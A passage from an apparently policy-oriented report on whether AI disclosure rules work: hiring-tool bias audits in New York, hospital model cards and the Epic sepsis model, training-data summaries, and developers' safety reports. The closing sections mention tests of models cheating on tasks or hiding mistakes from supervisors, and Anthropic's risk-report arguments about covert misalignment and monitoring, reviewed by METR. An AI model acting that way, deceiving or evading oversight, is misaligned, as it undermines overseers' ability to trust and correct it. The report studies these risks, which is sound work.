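The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaining, better training, technical advice from the city's technology office, and checks that employers renew their audits. The renewal checks are overdue, since Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the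 25 reports from 2023.

However, the department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. A better complaints system helps only people who know they have grounds to complain, so these refusals leave the main weakness in place.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) expects tougher enforcement in general, though this may not extend to hiring software. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. In August, a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still treated the Comptroller's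 findings as the main development under Local Law 144.

### Has anyone acted on a published audit?

The three academic studies of the law describe no applicant who used an audit to choose an employer, complain or sue. The audits would have been little help. Wright and colleagues found none that explained its figures well enough to guide an applicant, and employers don't have to explain that a lower ratio is worse. Even applicants who understood the figures couldn't compare the software with human recruiters, who may be more biased, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for them.

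Some employers changed their behaviour in response to the law rather than to a published result. One told Wright's team that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others were avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Applicants benefit from this only if the employer's new method is fairer than the old one.

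### A "first pancake"

One auditor defended the law to Groves and colleagues as a "first pancake", meaning a poor first attempt that makes later ones better. The law gave employers a standard measure of bias and a reason to hire someone to calculate it. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms in their collection. Some auditors said that the work got clients talking about how they used AI, and one described clients moving from denial to acceptance of bad results. Wright and colleagues think that the law is most likely to help in this way, by making employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools at all.

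The new audit market has few standards, though. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had treated another department of their own company as an independent auditor. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) criticises the law's metrics, data requirements and coverage of demographic groups, even though the writers' company, Eticas, sells audit software and profits from the law.

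The worst flaw is that employers take a legal risk by publishing an honest but unfavourable audit, but have so far risked very little by declaring themselves exempt. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and having the city publish every audit in one place. Together, these changes would make it much easier to recognise a missing audit as a breach.

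They would not require anyone to fix a biased tool. A minimum impact ratio would, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to choose data that make their tools look fair, which the present rules make easy. Illinois has not set a minimum ratio. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, its Human Rights Act has since 1 January 2026 required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way.

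## Do hospitals use the information they receive about clinical AI?

A hospital is much better placed than a job applicant to use information about AI. It can refuse to buy a tool, change the score at which the tool sends an alert, or switch it off. It employs doctors and IT staff who can understand technical documents, and it holds its patients' records, so it can check a developer's claims against what happened on its wards. American hospitals are therefore a favourable setting for testing disclosure from developers to deployers.

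### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

In January 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule, known as HTI-1, that applied to certified electronic health record systems, the software in which hospitals keep patients' files. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96 percent had it in 2021, according to HHS. These systems often include predictive tools, such as a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital within a month.

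From January 2025, a certified system that supplied such a tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool. The rule's term for these facts is "source attributes", but most people call the full set a model card.

| Subject | What the developer had to state |
|---|---|
| Origin and output | Who built the tool, who paid for it, and what its output means |
| Purpose | The intended patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
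| Limits | Known risks, and uses to avoid |
| Training data | Which patients the data included, and whether the tool uses race, sex or similar traits |
| Fairness | What the developer did to reduce bias |
| Testing | Accuracy and fairness in the developer's own tests and in any outside tests |
| Upkeep | How often the developer monitors and updates the tool |

ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the record-system developer had to fill in these facts for every predictive tool in its certified product, even those built by another company. (ONC, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, is the part of HHS that runs the certification programme.) If a hospital built a tool itself or bought one separately, the system had to provide fields that the hospital's staff could complete.

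The rule required plain language but let developers design the screens. A clinician might open the card from an alert, while a hospital committee might read it before switching the tool on. For example, a rural hospital might be considering a readmission score whose card states that the training data came from two city hospitals. The committee would then know to test the score on its own patients first, although the card alone wouldn't show that the score would fail on them.

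Developers could mark some fields as unavailable, including the results of outside tests and of tests on the hospital's own patients. A card could therefore comply with the rule without including the evidence a buyer would most want.

HHS nevertheless expected better-informed hospitals to choose more accurate tools for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It estimated that this alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years.

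### What Michigan found when it tested a sepsis model

The best-known case of a hospital checking a developer's figures also concerns sepsis. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, included in its software a sepsis model that recalculated each patient's score throughout the stay. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic's documentation reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

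*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. It compared the scores the model gave before the onset of sepsis with what later happened to each patient. The AUC was 0.63.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent of all stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67 percent of all sepsis cases.

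Doctors had already recognised many of the 843 cases, so even that figure overstates the model's value. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as a customer should before using it. This is a fair point about how hospitals should introduce such a tool, but by making it Epic also concedes that the figures in the documentation don't show how the model will perform at a particular hospital.

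A model's measured accuracy also depends on which scores the tester counts. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues returned to the Epic model at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and roughly chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of it. The model had partly been detecting the doctors' own suspicions, for example from the tests and drugs they ordered. A developer could truthfully print 0.87 on a model card, and a committee that didn't ask when the scores were taken would be badly misled.

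### What Epic and the hospitals did next

Michigan had stopped using the alerts before the 2021 study appeared. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. The hospital could not have learned of this problem from any document written before the pandemic.

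Epic overhauled the model in 2022. Ross (2022), in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, reported for the health news site STAT that the company had adopted a more standard definition of sepsis and reduced the model's reliance on doctors' antibiotic orders. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Independent testing and the press coverage it attracted thus influenced Epic in a way that the company's own documentation had not.

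Other hospitals kept the original model, and at least one had good results. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 patients in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. When doctors and pharmacists could see the model's warnings, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours when they could not. A model with mediocre accuracy can still help if it prompts the right person to act, so a hospital needs to test both how accurate the alerts are and how its staff respond to them.

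Results also vary between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. A single figure on a model card would have been wrong for most of these hospitals, even if it came from an honest outside test.

The HTI-1 facts might still have helped. A card for the original model would have shown that Epic developed it on data from three health systems. It would also have either given the results of outside tests or marked them as unavailable. A cautious committee could have taken missing results as a reason to run its own test. It is much harder to establish whether committees read the cards this way.

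### Did anyone read the cards?

Nobody has published figures on how often hospital staff opened the cards or how many fields developers left blank. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it predates the requirement.

Hospitals differed widely in how much they tested their predictive models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Sixty-five percent used predictive models, and most of these got models from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals with models, 61 percent had tested their accuracy on local data and 44 percent had tested them for bias. These answers are self-reported, and a hospital could say yes after a fairly superficial test. But the survey does show that many hospitals had staff who could use a developer's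 documentation, and that a large minority relied on the developer's claims about accuracy.

Before HTI-1, that documentation was incomplete. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared Epic's documents for 12 of its models with the reporting items recommended in 15 published guidelines. The median document covered 39 percent of the items that applied to it. The rule has probably made the documentation more complete, at least in the fields that developers couldn't mark as unavailable.

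Developers told HHS, plausibly, that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to read information about AI models. Having that information at the bedside also may not help them catch a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73 percent. Adding an image that showed which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. A model card differs from such an image, but a doctor in the middle of a case would have to use it under the same pressure.

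A committee has more time, and it needs to read a card only once before making a purchase that may affect thousands of patients. How often people open a card is therefore a poor measure of its value.

### The government drops the requirement

In December 2025, less than a year after the cards appeared, HHS proposed to abolish them in a rule called HTI-5. HHS wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It had also found no evidence that the cards had led any hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to think hospitals would find the information valuable, and that the predicted savings were not appearing.

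This reasoning is weak. Developers and hospitals would hold any records of who opened the cards, but had no duty to publish them. HHS cited no access logs and no survey of hospital committees. Its evidence about readers came from the developers, who had to pay for the cards and wanted to stop producing them. A year is also a short time to study a purchasing decision and publish the results. The lack of evidence does, however, count against the $3 billion estimate, which HHS had made without evidence of this kind.

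HHS had a better argument about fairness between companies. The rule covered certified record systems but not start-ups that sold the same kind of sepsis score directly to hospitals. Record-system developers called this "simply unacceptable", and HHS acknowledged that its legal powers did not let it treat similar products alike. The proposal also cited the cost to developers, the risk to innovation, and President Trump's January 2025 order to review AI rules made under the previous administration.

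Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters said the main readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams rather than its clinicians. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

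ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and removed only 14, but it still abolished the cards and a requirement that developers manage their tools' risks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the expected savings for the whole package, not for the cards alone. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system developers, broadly welcomed the rule.

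The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Developers must provide the cards until then. Afterwards they may still provide them, but a hospital that wants one will have to ask.

### What hospitals can consult instead

In the final rule, ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The FDA reviews some clinical AI tools as medical devices and publishes summaries of those it allows on the market. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools inside record systems fall outside this review.

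Even when a summary exists, it usually contains much less than a model card was supposed to. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 kinds of information about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Summaries published after the FDA issued guidelines on good practice in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher. Almost half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and 52 percent gave no measure of performance.

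In an earlier paper, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined the summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6 percent of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and about 82 percent did not give their ages. A children's hospital could not tell from most of these summaries whether anyone had tested the device on children.

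These scores measure disclosure rather than device quality, and the 17-point scale counts items regardless of which ones a particular buyer needs. The FDA sees confidential material that the summaries omit, so a device with a score of 2 may be excellent and thoroughly tested. But a hospital can't use that confidential evidence to decide whether the device suits its own patients.

The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The model card helped them do this by stating whether a tool used such traits. After December, hospitals will still have this duty but will no longer have the right to see the model card.

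Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this. A small hospital that takes whatever tools come with its record system has much less bargaining power and is less able to test the tools itself. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those that belonged to a larger health system, were more likely to test models locally. A neighbour's test results may not be a reliable substitute, because the Epic model's accuracy varied widely even among nine hospitals in the same network.

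## What can authors and artists do with summaries of training data?

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book can't check the training data, because only the developer has it. Recent laws in California and the European Union require developers to publish a summary of that data.

### What the two laws require

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and often run inside other companies' products.

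| | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A "high-level summary" on 12 topics, in any format | A "sufficiently detailed" summary on an official template |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026, for systems released or substantially changed since 2022 | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| Enforcement | No agency named; probably the state Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |
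| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what a developer must disclose in California, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, roughly how many items they contain, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they include copyrighted work or personal information. Systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence are exempt.

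The EU template is a six-page form on which developers name the large public datasets they used, their crawlers (programs that copy web pages) and the most relevant sites those crawlers visited, and describe what they did to respect opt-outs. They can report the amount of data in very broad ranges, such as "more than 10 trillion tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of a requirement to list the top 10 percent of sites by amount of content supplied.

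Only the EU law was meant to help copyright holders from the start. Its preamble says that the summary should help people with legitimate interests enforce their rights. But the same passage calls for a summary that is comprehensive "instead of technically detailed", as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. AB 2013 began as a consumer law. Shen and colleagues trace how it became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. After industry objected, a committee changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", and the Senate later let developers give ranges instead of exact numbers.

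### Was this novel in the data?

Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of disclosure. Suppose the novelist wants to know whether a developer used her 100,000-word book.

| Level | What the developer provides | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Size, types of source, whether any of it is copyrighted | Perhaps that the data included books |
| Data supply chain | How the developer collected or licensed the data, and from whom | Perhaps that it had a deal with her publisher |
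| Membership access | A yes or no answer about one item | Whether her novel was included |
| Subset access | A sample or a portion of the data | Yes, if the novel happens to be in it; otherwise very little |
| Full access | All the data | Whether her novel was included, and which copy |

Both laws require only the first two levels. Neither requires membership access, the minimum a developer would have to provide to answer her question.

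An author can't learn from a summary, even an honest and quite detailed one, whether the training data include their novel. A novel of about 130,000 tokens makes up one part in 77 million of a 10-trillion-token dataset, so adding or removing it would not change any figure in the summary. A statement that the data include copyrighted work doesn't help either. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something, so almost any large collection of recent text includes copyrighted work.

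A sample of the training data is little more useful to an author than a summary. A novelist might think there is a 50 percent chance that her novel is in the training data. If the developer then released a random 1 percent of its documents and the novel wasn't among them, she should lower her estimate only to 49.7 percent.

Authors and artists can check whether their work was in the training data if the summary identifies a public dataset exactly, because they can then search that dataset. They would also need to know which version the developer used and whether it filtered anything out before training.

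Even with membership access, people can disagree about what counts as inclusion. The data might contain a novelist's whole book, one chapter from a fan site, or three paragraphs quoted in a review. Shen and colleagues also warn that a search for exact phrases can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a copy full of scanning errors. If the developer answered "no", the novelist would have to trust that answer unless somebody with access to the data could check it.

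This is the specification gap in its plainest form, since the laws require one kind of information and their copyright purpose needs another.

### Asking the model instead

The novelist might test whether the model was trained on her book by prompting it to continue her opening chapter. If it doesn't reproduce her text, that proves little, because a model can retain a text without reproducing it on request. If it does, she has stronger evidence but not proof. The model may have learned the passage from quotations elsewhere, and Ken Liu and colleagues, cited by Shen and colleagues, found that language models can complete some passages word for word even when those passages were not in their training data.

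Most of the other statements the laws require are even harder for outsiders to check. Nobody can find out by questioning a chatbot how many documents its developer used, when the developer collected them, or whether it paid for them.

The enforcement gap is therefore wider for training data summaries than for food labels, where the FDA's 1994 samples could at least show how many were wrong. Shen and colleagues note that two agencies with different procedures share responsibility for American food labels, and that consumers cannot sue under federal law over a misleading one. Competitors can sue, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the juice maker POM Wonderful could bring a case against Coca-Cola over the labelling of a pomegranate drink. But an AI company has no way to test a rival's training data as POM could test a rival's drink in a laboratory, and it may not want to start a dispute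 over disclosure when its own summary is just as vague.

An author can add a "canary", such as an invented sentence that appears nowhere else, to the copy of her work on her website to test whether future models are trained on it. If a later model predicts that sentence unusually well, its developer probably trained it on that copy. Researchers are still working on canaries that survive data cleaning, and an author can't add one to copies of a book that are already in circulation.

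### When silence costs less

AB 2013 gives a developer that has infringed copyright little reason to disclose it. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. If a developer named 1,000 pirated novels in its summary and lost in court, it could owe $150 million. If it left them out, it would risk a penalty of $2,500 per violation, and only if somebody found out. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose not to comply.

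The state may still enforce the law. Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has asked for money to do so under the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. Authors could sue under the same statute, but they would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose its data, which is much harder than showing that they lost money because the developer used their books. They could win a court order or restitution, but no penalty. An author with good evidence would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

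The EU's larger fines give developers a strong reason to file a summary. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3 percent is €600 million. Developers have less reason to make the summary specific, because the AI Office will not audit the content of the training data, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

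### What developers have published

In the first months of the EU duty, when the AI Office could not yet fine anyone, large developers mostly ignored the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes how OpenAI, Google and Mistral released new models in late 2025 with only brief passages about training data in other documents. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar but very sparse document from Microsoft.

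The count then rose quickly. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December. Some of the increase reflects new models, but most of the largest developers started filing only as the enforcement date approached.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries from A+ to F on how clear and complete they are ("transparency") and on whether people can use them to exercise their rights ("usefulness").

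| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria AI | Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe | Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Midjourney | Image and video models | D | D+ |

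The researchers chose the questions and their weights, and a developer such as Bria, which reports using only licensed data, has much less to disclose under the template. The grades therefore measure how well a developer answered the questions that applied to it. An artist may not be able to look up a picture in the training data even if the developer received an A+.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a form can have nearly every box filled in and still contain few facts that an author could use. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, but the word "book" doesn't appear in it. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and it doesn't give the version. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists categories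 such as "community and general-interest sites". It ticked "Other" on the question about whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders.

The dates are puzzling too. The summary lists one crawler, GPTBot, and gives a collection period that starts in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Some of the material must have come from somebody else's crawl, which the form doesn't identify. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's Californian disclosure puts the start of data collection at around 2018. The two documents may count different things, but an author can't tell from them whether a 2015 blog was in the data.

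In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the sites it crawled. Mistral had not named its crawler, and Google had covered entire model families in a single document. The researchers also had trouble finding the summaries, some of which were several links away from the model's other documentation.

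By December, the group's preliminary list of missing summaries covered 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some may not need their own summary if they are variants of a model that has one. IBM, Writer and ServiceNow had models on the missing list but nothing on the list of published summaries.

The Californian statements are mostly shorter. OpenAI and Google each wrote one statement for all their systems. Google's covers products from Search to YouTube, and in it the company says that the data may include copyrighted material. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues judge that none is specific enough to protect copyright. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their statements on these early ones, which would make vague statements the norm.

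The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered copyright as well as security, but she did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

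### The trade-secret argument

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block AB 2013 three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later motion, reported in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), the company added that developers spend a great deal of time and money finding good data, and that enforcing the law would "gut the AI industry". It also argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

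California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely. He also found the trade-secret claim too abstract (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports California in the appeal and explains why in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

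xAI's argument is weak against the summaries that developers have actually published. A rival learns nothing from "publicly available data", and xAI has itself posted a statement of this kind. It has more force against the disclosure that authors need. A competitor with unlimited membership access could submit millions of titles and reconstruct much of a reading list that had cost a lot to assemble. Limiting searches to people who can show that they own the work would reduce this risk. Building a searchable index of trillions of tokens would still cost money, which a large developer could afford more easily than a volunteer project.

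### From a summary to a claim

It is unclear whether any author has relied on one of these summaries in a copyright case. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries included none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries did not list the sites it had scraped. Authors have obtained far more information by going to court. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a federal court let writers inspect the training data itself. This is the fullest level of access, but it is available only to people already in a lawsuit.

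Proving that a developer used a book would not necessarily win the case either. One federal judge in California ruled that Meta's use of 13 authors' books for training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The authors have asked to appeal, arguing that courts disagree on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. If the courts reject their view, better summaries will not close the impact gap, because an author who learns that a developer used her book will have no legal claim over the training. Readers who object could switch to another model, but Shen and colleagues doubt that there are many alternatives, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can.

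For now, the most useful item in a summary is often the crawler's name. An illustrator who reads that OpenAI uses GPTBot can add two lines to her website's robots.txt file to keep the crawler from collecting new drawings there. OpenAI says GPTBot is designed to obey such lines. The lines don't affect drawings OpenAI has already collected, or copies on a client's website, where only the client can edit the file.

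## Can outsiders judge a model's safety from its developer's reports?

Most of what the public knows about dangerous behavior in AI models comes from documents that developers write about their own models. An illustrator can check her server logs to see whether GPTBot still visits her website, but she can't check whether the model trained on her drawings would help someone attack a power grid or hide its mistakes from the people supervising it.

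### From model cards to risk reports

Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. It would state what the model was for, how its developers had tested it, and how its accuracy differed between groups of people. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted the format. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) points out that the people who read model cards are often developers too. They want to know whether they can build on a model without breaking a law or an ethical standard.

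The behaviour of a chatbot also depends on its instructions, its filters and the tools it can use, so the large developers now publish system cards, which cover the whole product. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documents for five leading models and found that Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail about the whole system. Anthropic described tests of the model's hacking ability, its behaviour when acting on its own, and its tendency to cheat on tasks. It also reported studies of the model's internal workings and an assessment of its welfare.

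Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 also includes an outside summary of how well the model can do AI research, contributed by METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. METR had access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task. But it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers of the card therefore get an independent judgement of evidence that comes mostly from the developer.

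A risk report goes further, because the developer has to argue that its models are safe enough, not just list test results. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties the company might later take on under its own safety policy. They concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, meaning actions in pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long.

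### What the documents leave out

Few developers write at such length. Mamirov and colleagues also read 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90 percent covered the model's design, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 65 percent mentioned safety testing, often superficially, and only about 20 percent covered ways to interpret how the model works. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, which can make even two cards hard to compare.

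Puhlfürß and colleagues drew up 43 ethical requirements, mostly from published guidelines, and checked ten model cards against them. All ten described the quality of the training or testing, and six assessed the risks of using the model. None explained how the developers would keep the model accurate over time. The sample is small, but half the cards came from lists that earlier researchers had praised, so a typical card is probably worse.

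Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search the web for documents on 50 AI models and grade how complete the documents were. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most developers scored below 60 percent. The biggest gap concerned deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of 200 possible points. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

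Some of these losses don't matter. The 50 models included vision systems, and software that recognises road signs doesn't need to be tested for deception. The baseline also came from Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which lists what developers must document for high-risk systems. The Act has a different list for general-purpose models.

Developers may have published information that their model cards omit. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) examines what developers disclose about the ethical sourcing of 26 models that write code, including consent for data, workers' pay and energy use. The models averaged 1.77 out of 5 when the researchers read only the model cards, and 2.82 when they followed the cards' references to papers and other documents. One automated tool listed a model's energy use as missing, although the developers had reported it as 131 megawatt-hours in their technical paper.

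Reading only the cards can reverse the apparent trend in disclosure. Among large changes between one release and the next, Xu and colleagues counted 14 declines and 7 improvements when they used the cards alone, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they included the linked documents. Even with the linked documents, between 58 and 85 percent of the models had no evidence for each of five social and labour topics, including fair wages and working conditions.

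### A score out of 100

The best-known measure of such disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. A foundation model is one that can serve as the basis for many products. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer's main model and give one point for each yes. In the first edition, 32 questions covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and 35 covered how people get and use it.

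| Edition | Developers | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 | 95 |

Smith and colleagues cite the 17-point fall after 2024 as a sign that companies have not become more open. The fall is real, but its size is hard to interpret because the Index's researchers rewrote many of the questions and added new companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. The earlier rise also needs careful interpretation, because in 2024 the researchers began asking developers to report on themselves. The average developer then revealed information on about 17 indicators that it had not published before, which makes this one of the few cases in which measuring transparency clearly increased it.

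A developer can earn a high score by answering many questions, even if its answers are false or its practices are poor. A company that describes its safety tests earns the same point whether the tests are excellent or useless. Mamirov and colleagues object that the Index depends on developers' cooperation and self-reporting. Xu and colleagues add that scores for a whole developer or project generally don't establish whether a document describes a particular model. The Index also doesn't record whether anybody used the information.

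A developer's score also depends on which questions are asked. In late 2025 xAI got 14 out of 100 on the Index, the joint lowest score, but about 80 percent from Mamirov and colleagues, who gave 45 percent of the weight to safety tests and critical risks. A buyer's impression of the company would depend heavily on which score they saw.

### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

Checking whether a developer's account is true requires seeing more than the developer publishes. METR has reviewed unpublished material for several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its October 2026 review is the most revealing because it shows how the withheld material changed an expert reader's mind.

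In discussing misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. Anthropic considers the expected harm from known misalignment low, and thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also argues that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

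Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

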